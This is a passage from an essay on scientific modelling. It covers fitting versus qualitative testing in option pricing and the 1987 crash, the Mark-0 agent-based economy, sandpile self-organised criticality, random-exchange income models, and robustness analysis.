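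Counting more carefully in the first ten days would help only if the errors were well under one per cent. It would be easier to put 5,000 individuals in an identical container and wait a day. They increase by 22 per cent without a cap but by only 10 per cent with one. The ecologist only has to find out whether crowded individuals multiply more slowly, and doesn't need to know the size of the cap.

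### Insurance that seemed to carry no risk

Bouchaud's main example of fitting too early is the Black-Scholes-Merton model of option prices, published in 1973. A put option is a kind of insurance that gives its owner the right to sell a share at an agreed price, the strike, however far the market has fallen.

The reasoning behind the model works even if the share has only two possible future prices. Suppose the share costs 100 now, will go to either 120 or 80, and there is no interest. A put with a strike of 100 will then pay 0 or 20. The seller of the put can match that payoff by borrowing half a share, selling it for 50, and adding 10 of their own money to hold 60 in cash. Buying back the half share later will cost 60 or 40, which leaves 0 or 20. The put should therefore cost 10, the amount the seller had to add.

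Surprisingly, the put's price doesn't depend on the odds that the share will rise. If the share has a 90 per cent chance of rising, the put pays only 2 on average. But if the put sold for 2, anyone could buy it together with half a share for 52, and end up with 60 whichever way the share went. Buyers would bid the put's price up to 10, where this certain profit disappears.

The full model consists of countless tiny steps of this kind, and the seller adjusts the hedge after each one. The price of the insurance does not depend on whether the market is likely to rise, and the seller takes no risk. This works only if the share price moves continuously, so that the seller always has time to adjust.

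If the share drops straight to 50, the put pays 50 but the hedge is worth only 60 − 25 = 35, so the seller is 15 short. A jump to 150 also costs the seller 15. If the share stays at 100, the seller keeps the whole 10. The seller therefore makes money while the price is calm and loses it when the price moves sharply, so a long calm period makes the hedge look safer than it is. Bouchaud recalls that in the early 1990s it was even accepted practice to remove "aberrant" events before calibrating.

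In the example, the free parameter is the size of the move. If the put trades at 12 instead of 10, we can assume the share moves by 24 instead of 20, and the model fits again. Traders do the same with the real formula by adjusting the volatility, a measure of how widely the share price swings. The value that reproduces an option's market price is its *implied volatility*. Hagan, Kumar and colleagues note in *Managing Smile Risk* that this value is unique for each option, because a higher volatility always gives a higher price. Matching a single option's price is therefore no evidence for the model.

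Two options on the same share can test the model. If the share moves by 20, a put with a strike of 90 should cost 5. If that put trades at 7 instead, its price implies a move of 24, while the price of the put with a strike of 100 still implies a move of 20. The model can't fit both prices, because it gives the share only one size of move. In real markets, implied volatilities do vary with the strike, forming a curve called the *volatility smile*.

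This contradiction was not always so obvious. Sornette (2014), in *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014) Puzzles, Ising and Agent-Based models*, recounts how market prices moved closer to the formula's prices after the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, then diverged from them permanently in the crash of 19 October 1987. They converged partly because more and more traders were using the formula. The good fit in those years was therefore not an independent test of the model, because its use was helping to produce the prices it fitted.

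### Hedging and the crash of 1987

The Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987, and no economic news that day seemed important enough to explain it. Many funds were using *portfolio insurance*, which meant imitating puts with the seller's hedge instead of buying them. This hedge requires selling more as prices fall. In the example, it means selling half a share in total when the price is at the strike, and close to a whole share once the put is almost certain to pay.

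The Black-Scholes-Merton model assumes that these sales have no effect on the price. Suppose instead that every fall of 1 per cent makes the insurers sell enough to push the price down by a further *g* per cent. Then

total fall = initial fall / (1 − g).

An initial fall of 5 per cent stays at 5 per cent if g is 0, but grows to 10 per cent if g is 0.5 and 25 per cent if g is 0.8. If g is 1 or more, the selling never dies out. Investors who rely on a model that leaves out crashes can therefore help to cause one.

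There is good evidence that portfolio insurance made the fall worse. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* estimates that it accounted for 12 to 24 per cent of the selling in S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to trade the index later at a fixed price. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the presidential commission that investigated the fall concluded that portfolio insurance made the crash more severe, both directly and indirectly. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* also describes how initial losses led to further rounds of selling.

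It is less clear that hedging explains the whole crash. The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes a "cascade theory" as perhaps the most widely held view. In this theory, portfolio insurers drove futures below the price of the shares. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which lowered share prices and set off more insurance selling. CFTC (1988), a report by the American futures regulator, examined the same theory. But intraday trading records did not support the idea that the two strategies interacted to cause the fall, and markets also fell steeply in countries where portfolio insurance was rare.

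Bouchaud says in one place that hedging considerably amplified the crash, and in another that the belief in zero risk led to it. The first claim is much better supported, and it is enough for his argument. Someone could have found the missing feedback without calibrating anything, by asking what would happen if everyone hedged in the same way. This is easier to see in hindsight. Sornette cites an analysis showing that part of this feedback increases volatility, but that analysis appeared in 1998, after the crash.

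### A perfect fit that moves the wrong way

In 1994 Bruno Dupire, and separately Emanuel Derman and Iraj Kani, published a way to remove the contradiction between the volatilities implied by different options. In their *local volatility* models, volatility depends on the asset's price and the date. A trader can choose this dependence so that a single model reproduces all of today's option prices.

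Hagan and colleagues showed that such a model predicts the volatility smile will move in the opposite direction to the price. In the model, an option's implied volatility is roughly the local volatility at the price halfway between the current price and the strike. Suppose the price is 100, and implied volatility is 20 per cent for a strike of 100 and 24 per cent for strikes of 90 and 110. Once calibrated, the model has its lowest local volatility at a price of 100. If the price then rises to 110, the halfway point is 100 for a strike of 90, so the bottom of the smile moves down to about 90. A more exact formula in the paper gives 95. In the markets Hagan and colleagues describe, the smile usually moves in the same direction as the price.

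This matters because traders use the predicted change in volatility to correct their hedges. If the prediction has the wrong sign, the correction makes the hedge worse. Hagan and colleagues conclude that local volatility hedges often do worse than plain Black-Scholes hedges, even though Black-Scholes needs a different volatility for each strike. They proposed SABR, a model in which volatility is itself random and correlated with the price. It can also fit the smile for any single expiry date, but its smile moves with the price. As with the two growth curves, a good fit to current data doesn't show which model will predict changes correctly.

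In *Smile dynamics*, Ciliberti, Bouchaud and Potters (2008) called local volatility a victory of the "fit only" approach and said its prediction was the complete opposite of reality, which goes too far for stock indices. Their smiles are mostly slopes, with higher implied volatilities at lower strikes. Suppose an index stands at 100, and implied volatility is 0.2 percentage points higher for a strike of 99 than for 100. The index then falls to 99. If every strike keeps its old volatility, the volatility for a strike equal to the index price rises by 0.2 points. If the whole curve moves with the index, it stays the same. In this example, the *skew stickiness ratio* is the actual change in that volatility divided by 0.2, so it is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

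Fukasawa (2026), in *Short-maturity skew stickiness ratio under local volatility*, proved that the skew stickiness ratio approaches 2 in local volatility models as expiry approaches. Fukasawa (2026), in *On the Skew Stickiness Ratio*, cites measured values of around 1.5 for S&P 500 and Euro Stoxx 50 options with a month to a few years left, and lower values in recent years. Vargas, Dao and Bouchaud (2013), in *Skew and implied leverage effect*, found values above 2 for S&P 500 and German DAX options close to expiry. All these values are positive, which means that volatility rises when a stock index falls, as local volatility predicts, but the model gets the size of the rise wrong.

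### Tests that tuning can't rescue

A qualitative test is useful when its result does not depend on the exact values of the parameters. In the model of portfolio insurance, hedging makes a fall bigger for every positive value of g. If real hedgers made falls smaller, no positive value of g would make the model fit.

The simplest test is whether a model gets the direction of a response right. The share of predators rose when fishing stopped, as Volterra's model predicts. A researcher can also look for a threshold. In the insurance model, selling starts to feed itself without limit at g = 1, so adding hedgers gradually should eventually have a sudden effect. A mechanism without a threshold would produce a steady worsening instead.

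Removing the supposed cause is often more informative. Setting g = 0 shrinks the fall from 25 per cent to 5. If a more detailed simulation still produced the full crash after its hedgers stopped trading, something else in the simulation would have to be causing it. This test is harder in a real market because regulators can't rerun October 1987 without the insurers. Gore's group ran a similar test on bacteria, and the fluctuations disappeared when they supplied less food.

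Some models behave in different ways depending on their parameters, so a modeller can tune even their qualitative behaviour. To judge such a model, we need to know how much of its parameter space produces the behaviour in question. For example, a model that produces crises over a wide range of parameter values is more convincing than one that produces them only at one carefully chosen point. A *phase diagram* maps which behaviour appears at which values.

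### A map of an artificial economy

Bouchaud (2024), in *Navigating through Economic Complexity*, argues that researchers should draw the phase diagram of an agent-based model before they calibrate it. His example is Mark-0, a simulated economy with many firms and a household sector treated as a single unit. Households spend a fraction of their savings and buy less from firms that charge more. Each firm follows rules of thumb. It cuts production and lays people off when it makes more than it can sell, and it hires when demand exceeds its output. A firm that runs short of money borrows, and goes bankrupt when its debt exceeds a set multiple of its expected sales. Households and the surviving firms then cover the debt.

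Mark-0 has about a dozen free parameters, but two largely determine the model's behaviour. R is the speed at which firms hire divided by the speed at which they fire. Θ (theta) is the level of debt, as a multiple of sales, at which a firm goes bankrupt, so a high Θ means easy credit. The phase diagram has four phases, and R꜀ is the critical value of R.

| Hiring speed (R) | Credit limit (Θ) | What the economy does |
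|---|---|---|
| Below R꜀ | Any | Collapses into mass unemployment and falling prices |
| Above R꜀ | High | Full employment with inflation |
| Above R꜀ | Intermediate | High employment, interrupted by repeated crises |
| Above R꜀ | Low | Some lasting unemployment and a steady stream of bankruptcies |

The collapse at low R is easy to understand. A firm that lays people off reduces what households can spend, so other firms sell less and lay people off too. If firms fire faster than they hire, hiring in good months doesn't replace the jobs lost in bad ones. The repeated crises are more surprising because no outside shock causes them. Bouchaud and his colleagues later explained them mathematically with a simpler model. Changing the other parameters or the details of the rules shifts the boundaries between phases, but the same phases remain.

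To study policy, Bouchaud and his colleagues gave the model a central bank that raises interest rates when inflation or employment is above target. Moderate reactions steadied the economy, but beyond a sharp boundary, stronger ones caused large swings in unemployment. In the standard models that central banks use, a sufficiently strong response is supposed to prevent such swings.

A 2020 study used Mark-0 to simulate the pandemic by cutting consumption and productivity for a few months. The model economy recovered quickly from a three-month shock, even if consumption fell by about half and productivity by about 30 per cent. A six-month shock could leave the economy permanently depressed if consumption fell by 40 per cent, and with a nine-month shock, only very mild cuts avoided a permanent slump. Easy credit for firms could prevent the slump, but higher inflation followed.

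Inflation did rise sharply in 2021. Bouchaud says it would be "preposterous" to claim that Mark-0 had predicted this, but thinks the model captured part of the story. It deserves about that much credit, because inflation could only go up, go down or stay much the same, so one correct direction is not strong evidence. The model also left out the interrupted supply chains that helped raise prices. Bouchaud concedes that the tipping points of a real economy are hard to locate. He uses this as a reason for governments to be generous in a crisis, but the phase diagram can't be used to work out how generous they should be.

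### Stiff and sloppy parameters

Even a dozen parameters are too many to explore exhaustively. A full grid with ten values of each would need 10¹² simulations. Fortunately, many models depend strongly on only a few combinations of parameters, which researchers call *stiff*, and hardly at all on the rest, which they call *sloppy*.

In the capped population, the growth rate is stiff and the cap is sloppy over the first ten days. Raising the growth rate by 10 per cent increases the population on day 10 by 22 per cent, while raising the cap by 10 per cent increases it by less than 0.1 per cent. Combinations matter because parameters can offset each other. If the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, raising both by the same amount changes nothing in this model, but raising one and lowering the other changes the population a great deal.

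For a bigger model, researchers measure how far its output moves when each parameter changes by a small percentage. They put the results in a matrix whose eigenvectors are combinations of parameters. The stiff combinations have large eigenvalues, and typically there are only two or three of them. In Mark-0 the stiff combinations point towards the nearest phase boundary, so Bouchaud and his colleagues could follow them from one phase to the next. This method found all four phases again with far less searching.

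Sloppiness is another reason not to calibrate too early. If the data barely depend on a parameter, a slightly different data set could give it a very different fitted value. This does no harm as long as the parameter stays unimportant.

Bouchaud also suggests following the sloppy combinations to zero or infinity to get a simpler model, but this can be risky. If we let the sloppy cap of 10,000 go to infinity, we get the unlimited model, which is simpler and fits the first ten days just as well. By day 50, though, the cap is no longer sloppy. Raising it by 10 per cent raises the population by 9.5 per cent, while the same change in the growth rate adds only 2.8 per cent. A parameter is sloppy only with respect to particular observations, so before removing one, modellers should check whether it matters in the conditions where they plan to use the model.

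### The case for fitting early

The best argument against testing qualitatively first is that too many models pass. Economists often judge agent-based models by *stylised facts*, broad regularities that appear in many data sets. In financial markets, for example, very large price changes are more common than a normal curve implies, and turbulent days tend to come in clusters. Platt (2019) points out in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* that a great many models reproduce similar lists of these facts, although their traders and firms follow very different rules. If ten mechanisms all produce clusters of turbulent days, we can't tell from the clusters which one is at work.

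Platt adds that most studies of large models go no further than this. Modellers often adjust the parameters by hand until the stylised facts appear, and then present the same facts as evidence for the model. This is as circular as fitting a curve to data and then citing the fit as evidence, and it's harder to detect because nobody reports a numerical measure of error.

Qualitative success is also easy to declare. If 40 people guess at random whether inflation will rise or fall, about 20 will be right, and they are the ones we will hear from. A modeller can reduce this problem by saying in advance which result would count as a failure, and by predicting several things. Someone who guesses has a one in two chance of getting one direction right, but only a one in 32 chance of getting five unrelated directions right.

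People who make decisions usually also need to know how large an effect is. Hedging amplifies a fall whether g is 0.5 or 0.8, but a bank that prepares for a fall of 10 per cent may not survive one of 25 per cent. Bouchaud doesn't really answer this objection. In *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents*, he says that the numbers from agent-based models should not be taken at face value, and recommends using the models to generate scenarios. The bank can learn from a scenario that hedgers may make a crash worse, but not how much capital to hold.

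Fitting can also expose a wrong mechanism. Traders could see that Black-Scholes-Merton was inconsistent without a theory of crashes, because fitting it to several options on one share gave several volatilities for that share. Similarly, Fowler measured a ratio of 4.0016 where Bohr's model predicted 4. Both models had fewer free parameters than there were measurements, so they could fail to fit. Local volatility's flaws were harder to detect because the model has an entire adjustable function that can match every option price on a given day.

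Quantitative methods also have weaknesses. Researchers often fit an agent-based model by comparing a few summary statistics from the simulation with those from real data. Platt notes that the choice of statistics is arbitrary and may miss important behaviour. He compared several methods and found that Bayesian ones, which give a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best one, consistently did better. But he concluded that the methods needed further development before they could definitively calibrate a large model.

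### Choosing the order

Bouchaud's order, testing a mechanism qualitatively before fitting it, works best when people intend to use a model in conditions they have no data for. This is true for central banks planning for a crisis, and for an ecologist who has ten days of counts and wants to know about day 50. The order is also better when using a model can change what it describes, as happened with portfolio insurance, because a fit to earlier data can't include the effects of the model's later widespread use.

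If a model will stay within the range of its data and its mistakes will soon show up, there is less reason to test its mechanism qualitatively before fitting it. An engineer can use a fitted law to pump toothpaste and correct the law the same afternoon. A trader pricing an option very similar to ones already on the market can use local volatility to interpolate the price, even with doubts about how the smile will move next week. More ambitiously, economists used data-driven agent-based models to forecast the British economy a few months after the first pandemic lockdown, and Bouchaud himself calls their results remarkable.

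Measurement also has to come first when rival mechanisms predict changes in the same direction. For example, the local volatility model correctly predicts that a stock index's volatility rises when the market falls, so researchers had to measure the size of the rise to find the model's error.

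## When do toy models mislead?

Traders who trusted local volatility mistook a good fit for a correct mechanism. People can make a similar mistake with a toy model if its results merely look like something real. The best-known case began with a model of a sandpile.

### The sandpile and real sand

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed a toy model to explain why so many things in nature have no typical size. Earthquakes, for example, range from tremors too weak to feel to shocks that flatten cities. A magnet at its critical temperature also has aligned patches of every size, but someone has to set it to that temperature. Bak and his colleagues wanted a system that would reach a critical state without tuning, which they called *self-organised criticality*.

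Manna's *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality* gives the rules in their simplest form. Each square of a grid holds a column of up to three grains. A grain lands on a random square. A column that reaches four grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Columns at the edge have fewer neighbours, so some of their grains fall off the grid. The next grain lands only after the toppling stops. The size of an avalanche is the number of topplings.

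```
Start    Grain added   Centre    Right edge   Bottom edge
         to centre     topples   topples      topples
1 2 0    1 2 0         1 3 0     1 3 1        1 3 1
2 3 3    2 4 3         3 0 4     3 1 0        3 2 0
0 3 1    0 3 1         0 4 1     0 4 2        1 0 3
```

Here one grain causes three topplings, and two grains fall off the board.

While the columns are low, most grains stay near where they land and the pile grows. Once many columns hold three grains, one more grain can start an avalanche that carries many others over the edge. The average height therefore settles at the level where grains leave as fast as they arrive.

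Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988), in *Self-organized criticality*, reported avalanches of all sizes in this state, up to the size of the board. On a board 50 squares wide, the frequency of an avalanche was inversely proportional to its size, so avalanches of 100 topplings were about a tenth as common as avalanches of 10. The power law still held when they removed up to a quarter of the links between neighbouring squares at random. They took this as a sign that the mechanism didn't depend on details and could operate in many systems.

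They wrote that they were interested in general behaviour and "not in sand piles, per se". But they ended the paper by inviting readers to demonstrate self-organised criticality at home, with damp sand in a shoebox. As the sand dries, it slips in a series of small and large slides.

Seeing slides of different sizes is a much weaker result than finding a power law, and laboratory tests on sand matched the theory poorly. Manna describes one experiment in which a slowly turning drum tilted the surface of the grains and an electrical sensor recorded them as they fell. The record had a preferred range of frequencies, whereas the theory predicted fluctuations on all time scales. In another experiment, researchers dropped sand onto a disc and weighed what fell off. Small piles roughly followed the predicted pattern, but large ones did not.

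*Emergence and complexity in theoretical models of self-organized criticality* (2017) attributes the difference between real sand and the model to inertia. A rolling grain keeps going and knocks others loose, so a large slide carries away more sand than is needed to make the slope stable. Suppose sand begins to slide when its slope reaches 32 degrees and stops only when the slope is down to 30. The pile then has to regain two degrees before the next big slide, so large slides of similar size alternate with quiet periods. In the model, a grain moves one square and stops. *Patterns and Collective Behavior in Granular Media* argues similarly that real sand can't be critical in the strict sense because it starts and stops sliding at different angles.

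This explanation suggests trying grains that stop more easily. In *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice*, Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and colleagues (1996) slowly dropped rice into the narrow gap between two glass plates. Long grains, but not rounder ones, produced the behaviour that Bak and his colleagues had predicted. Long grains rub against each other more and pack together in more ways, which helps stop them before they gather speed.

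The sandpile model's mechanism can therefore operate in a real pile, but only if friction overcomes inertia. Frette and colleagues concluded that self-organised criticality depends on how a system loses energy and is less universal than physicists first thought. This failure was useful because it gave researchers something definite to check before applying the model to a new system.

Some of the model's admirers never checked whether it applied. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) describes how a fairly precise claim, that some systems tune themselves to a critical point, grew into the belief that every power law is evidence of such tuning. Bak's popular book *How Nature Works* discussed both solar flares and word frequencies. The energies of solar flares follow a power law over more than eight orders of magnitude, and the idea of self-tuning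 has led to productive research on them. Watkins and his colleagues think the idea almost certainly has nothing to do with word frequencies.

They also report that researchers who ran more simulations of the original sandpile never managed to determine its exponents precisely. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld had hoped to explain *flicker noise*, in which halving the frequency of a fluctuation doubles its power. Other physicists soon found that in the sandpile, halving the frequency quadruples the power, as in an ordinary random walk. Later models with some randomness in the toppling, including one designed to imitate the rice, behave much more as the theory requires.

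### Incomes from random exchange

Real sand didn't behave like the sandpile model. The results of Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's money-exchange model do resemble real data, but its mechanism, in which random pairs of agents pool their money and split it at random, is hard to believe.

We can derive the model's exponential distribution by considering all the pairs of agents with 40 between them. An exchange makes every division of the 40 equally likely. Once the distribution has settled, pairs with 30 and 10 must therefore be as common as pairs with 20 and 20, or with 39 and 1. If f(m) is the proportion of agents with an amount close to m, then f(m₁) × f(m₂) can depend only on the total, m₁ + m₂. An exponential curve has this property, because multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, and no other smooth curve has it. If the average amount is T, then

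share of agents with more than m = exp(−m/T).

About 5 per cent of agents (exp(−3) = 0.0498) have more than three times the average amount of money, and together they hold about 20 per cent of the total. About 63 per cent of agents have less than the average. This inequality arises even if all agents start with the same amount and none is cleverer or greedier than the rest.

Yakovenko and Rosser (2009) report that most people's incomes do follow an exponential curve, which keeps its shape from year to year. Christian Silva and Yakovenko found that the curve described 97 to 99 per cent of the population in American data for 1983 to 2001. Higher incomes follow a power law and fluctuate much more. The simple model can't produce these top incomes. It predicts that only about one person in 485 million earns more than 20 times the average, but many thousands of Americans do.

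Modellers can produce the missing power-law tail by having agents save part of their money before each exchange, with some saving more than others. *Modelling Inequality* (Thébault, Bradley and Reutlinger, 2018) treats this change as a de-idealisation, because real people do save.

Critics object to the exchange itself. The economist Thomas Lux called the model a "burglar economy", in which nobody who disliked risk would agree to take part. In *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006), Lux, Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen and Paul Ormerod argued that exchange alone can't explain income in an industrial economy, because production creates income and the total isn't fixed. They also accused the modellers of confusing transactions with income.

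The exchange model tracks the money that agents hold, while the tax data record what people earn. A teacher who earns £3,000 a month and spends all of it, for example, has an income of £36,000 a year but almost no money at the end of any month. Even Reutlinger and colleagues call the agents' money income.

Yakovenko and Rosser defend the fixed total by distinguishing money from wealth. People can produce goods such as apples, they say, but not money. When one person pays another, the buyer loses exactly what the seller gains. Only a central bank can create more money, and if it does so slowly, the distribution has time to adjust, much as a kettle on a low flame has a definite temperature at every moment. This is a good answer for money, but it makes the comparison with income harder to justify, since production adds to income.

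Other defenders drop or reinterpret the fixed total. *The Effects of Taxes on Wealth Inequality in Artificial Chemistry Models* (2020) points out that some exchange models include taxes, so a fixed total is not essential to the approach. *Kinetic models of immediate exchange* (2015) says the models can be read as including production and consumption spread evenly over the population, but admits that nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of the individual transactions. The physicist Joseph McCauley largely agreed with the four economists. In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, he wrote that he had long made many of the same criticisms, but he disputed others and part of their remedy.

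Thébault and colleagues try to mediate. They note that economists had stochastic models long before the physicists arrived. David Champernowne published one in 1953 that produces a power law without any individual choices, and Jacob Mincer complained in 1958 that such models shed no light on the economics. Thébault and colleagues argue that an idealisation can be acceptable for one purpose and unacceptable for another. Someone who wants to know why income distributions have a similar shape in many countries may be able to ignore the details of production, but someone who wants to reduce inequality in one country can't.

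That division seems fair, but a model for the first purpose still needs some evidence that its mechanism operates. Matching one curve provides very little evidence, because many kinds of random shuffling lead to the exponential. They do so because it is the most disordered way to share out a fixed total when nobody can have less than zero.

### From a toy result to policy advice

The exchange model could easily mislead someone into concluding that redistribution is futile. If a government in the model shared out all the money equally, inequality would soon return, with the variance back to 98 per cent of its old value after ten exchanges each.

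The moral depends on the government acting only once. Suppose that after every round of exchanges it takes 10 per cent of everyone's money and shares the proceeds equally. The standard deviation then falls from 100 to about 77 per cent of the average and stays there. The basic model also always gives the richest tenth of agents 33 per cent of the money. Thébault and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Piketty, who puts the top tenth's share of income at slightly more than 20 per cent in Scandinavia in the 1970s and 50 per cent in the United States in the 2000s. A policymaker needs to understand that difference, but nothing in the model could make the share vary between countries or periods.

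In 2014, Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford University, gave the name *chameleon* to a model misused in this way. Its assumptions have a doubtful connection to the real world, but people apply its conclusions there uncritically. The name refers to how supporters change their claims about the model when challenged. They present the conclusion as a finding about the economy until a sceptic questions the assumptions. Then they reply that every model has unrealistic assumptions, or that the model was only meant to explore an idea.

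One of his examples is a model by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz, who argued that high leverage is optimal for banks, meaning that a bank should fund itself almost entirely with borrowed money, including deposits, rather than shareholders' money. In the model, customers accept a lower interest rate in exchange for being able to withdraw their money at any time. The bank can also arrange its investments so that it never fails to repay them.

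Suppose a bank has assets of 100, its shareholders require a return of 3 per cent, and its depositors accept 2 per cent. Each unit of shareholders' money that the bank replaces with deposits saves it 0.01 a year, so it should replace as much as it can. This conclusion follows directly from the assumptions.

The result can reverse if the assets are risky. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that they fall in value by 5. A bank with 90 of deposits survives the loss, but a bank with 97 fails. The extra 7 of deposits saves 0.07 a year. If a failure costs society 20, the expected cost is 0.2 a year, almost three times the saving. The original model can't be used to decide how much banks should borrow, because it leaves out the main reason for limiting their borrowing.

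DeAngelo and Stulz can defend their model as a how-possibly explanation. Many economists attributed high bank leverage to tax breaks, deposit insurance and badly motivated managers, but the model produces high leverage without any of these. Pfleiderer would have little reason to object if people used the model only for that purpose. He was not neutral, since he and his colleague Anat Admati were campaigning for banks to rely more on shareholders' money, but his argument applies equally to models that support his own side.

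His remedy is to filter a model's assumptions through what we already know about the world before using the model for advice. A model can pass with false assumptions if they don't matter for the decision, but an assumption that banks never fail does matter for a rule about bank failures. Other theorists may still find a model that fails the filter useful.

*Economic Models in the Wild* (2026), a study of how people use economic models in policy debates, distinguishes explanatory, critical and policy arguments. DeAngelo and Stulz were making a critical argument against the claim that only distortions cause high leverage, so they needed one consistent counterexample. Someone making a policy argument, such as recommending a rule for banks, must also show that real banks resemble the ones in the model. Bouchaud likewise prefers to experiment with monetary policy in agent-based models that are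 more realistic than toy models.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The usual safeguard is *robustness analysis*, in which a modeller changes one doubtful assumption, keeps the rest and checks whether the result still holds. The biologist Richard Levins summed up the idea in 1966 when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If several models are false in different ways but produce the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one of the falsehoods. Volterra's principle still held when modellers did this kind of check, while Schelling's result for mild preferences was found to depend on the size of the neighbourhood.

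Drăgulescu and Yakovenko checked their model by varying its assumptions. In one version, every payment was a dollar. In another, it was a random fraction of the average amount of money per person in the whole population, and in a third, a random fraction of the average held by the two people trading. They also tried a version with firms that borrow, hire workers and choose their output to maximise profit. All of these versions gave the same exponential distribution of money.

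Other changes alter the distribution of money. If the payer always hands over a third of their money, as in an earlier model by Ispolatov, Krapivsky and Redner, very few agents end up with almost nothing. The derivation above fails for this rule because an exchange and its reverse are no longer equally likely. For example, if an agent with 90 pays 30 to an agent with 30, both end up with 60. To reverse this, the second agent would have to pay back half of their money, which the rule doesn't allow.

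Debt also affects the distribution. Suppose agents have $1,000 each on average and can borrow up to $800. The distribution is still exponential, but it now starts at −$800 and its standard deviation rises from $1,000 to $1,800. If agents can borrow without limit, the distribution keeps spreading and never settles. These failures show that the exponential depends on a limit on debt and a suitable rule for payments.

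In 2011 the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued that modellers expect too much from robustness analysis. The variants of a model are rarely independent, since they usually share many assumptions that nobody has varied. If one of those assumptions is false and is responsible for the result, the variants can all agree and still be wrong. They concluded that the method can help us discover hypotheses about causes but can't confirm them.

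The sandpile model shows how a toy model can mislead. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld removed links at random and still found a power law, but in every version a grain stopped as soon as it had moved. Testing more patterns of missing links would not have shown how inertia affects the result.

Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended their earlier account of the method in a 2012 reply. They distinguish assumptions about the supposed cause from assumptions that only make the mathematics manageable. In their view, a result that still holds when the second kind change is less likely to be a by-product of convenient mathematics. They don't claim that this check can replace evidence about the cause itself.

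Another philosopher, Jonah Schupbach, argued in 2018 that the variants needn't be independent in general. A new variant is useful if it rules out a rival explanation of the result that the earlier ones left open. Removing links from the sandpile ruled out only the possibility that the power law required a perfectly regular grid. The rice experiment was more valuable because the researchers varied something that all the models shared.

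Schupbach's standard is the most useful of these because it gives a modeller a way to choose the next variant. But it helps only with rivals that somebody has thought of, so Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's warning still holds. A modeller working alone is likely to overlook the same assumption in every version. Someone who studies the target directly, such as an engineer who handles grain, has a better chance of noticing it.

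### Mechanism or artefact?

A good first check on a striking toy-model result is how many different things the model gets right. In *Relation between self-organized criticality and grain aspect ratio in granular piles* (2012), researchers built piles of rice, lentils, quinoa and mung beans. Avalanches in three of the four appeared to follow a power law. The researchers then applied two more tests. Results for piles of different sizes had to fall on a single curve after rescaling, and the exponents had to satisfy an equation from the theory. Only rice passed all three tests, so relying on the power law alone would have wrongly counted two other grains as successes.

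It also helps to look beyond the range where the pattern first appeared. Small piles of sand seemed to follow the sandpile model, and the mismatch with the model showed up only in larger piles.

A model that captures a real mechanism should also match facts it wasn't built to reproduce. In the exchange model, an agent with five times the mean wealth has, on average, three times the mean after one exchange and twice the mean after two. Large fortunes shrink quickly, and rich agents differ from poor ones only in their recent luck. Economists could test this by following the same people for years instead of comparing the distribution in different years. A surgeon who earns a high income this year will probably earn one next year, partly because of training, which the model leaves out. The model can reproduce the shape of the whole distribution and still be wrong about why particular people are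 rich or poor.

An artefact often comes from a feature of the model that the target lacks. The sharp threshold near 0.275 in Schelling's model, for instance, comes from counting eight neighbours on a grid. With the long grains of rice, by contrast, the predicted avalanches depended on friction, a property of real grains, and they disappeared when the experimenters used grains with less of it.

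## Why keep toy models when detailed simulations are possible?

The sandpile model misled people because it left out inertia, so the obvious fix is to add it. Computers can now simulate thousands of grains of rice, each with its own shape, weight and speed. Researchers also simulate the people of a whole city and the molecules of a whole bacterium. With this much detail possible, toy models may seem outdated, a method from when scientists had to calculate by hand.

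Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, answered a version of this argument when computers were much less powerful. He imagined a "brute force" model that copied an ecosystem one to one, with perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, and gave three reasons for not building it. Some of the parameters would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers could not solve the equations. And even if someone did solve them, the answer would be a complicated expression that meant nothing to us. Faster computers have largely removed the second obstacle, but the other two remain.

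Levins thought that biologists can't maximise the generality, realism and precision of their models all at once. Fishery biologists give up generality. They forecast one stock of fish precisely by measuring the few things that matter to it in the short run. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism. They use equations like Volterra's, which give exact results for any predator and prey, and hope that the false assumptions do little harm. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models could show that a species in an unpredictable environment should evolve to use a wider range of conditions, but not how much wider.

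In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that these qualities can rise together. For example, adding a term for crowding makes Volterra's equations more realistic, and also more general, because setting the term to zero gives back the old equations. The objection is logically correct, but someone still has to measure the crowding in every population, so the practical difficulty remains. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* examines a related trade-off in three case studies and similarly finds no strict theoretical limit, and it finds that the best balance depends heavily on context.

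Bonini's paradox is that as a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as baffling as the system itself. It is named after Charles Bonini, a Stanford business professor who published a simulation of a firm in 1963. The paradox is only a tendency, and some very large models escape it.

### What detail can buy

Economists who build detailed models have good answers to the sceptics. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) describes simulations whose agents have incomes, jobs or suppliers copied from real records, or whose output follows a real economy over time. Schelling's checkerboard has neither feature, so the paper classes it as theory-driven.

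Detailed simulations let people test a particular policy in a particular place. John Geanakoplos and colleagues simulated the housing market of Washington, D.C., and reproduced its course from 1997 to 2009. They then simulated other policies and found that higher interest rates would have done little to prevent the bubble, while stricter limits on loan size relative to house value would have done much more.

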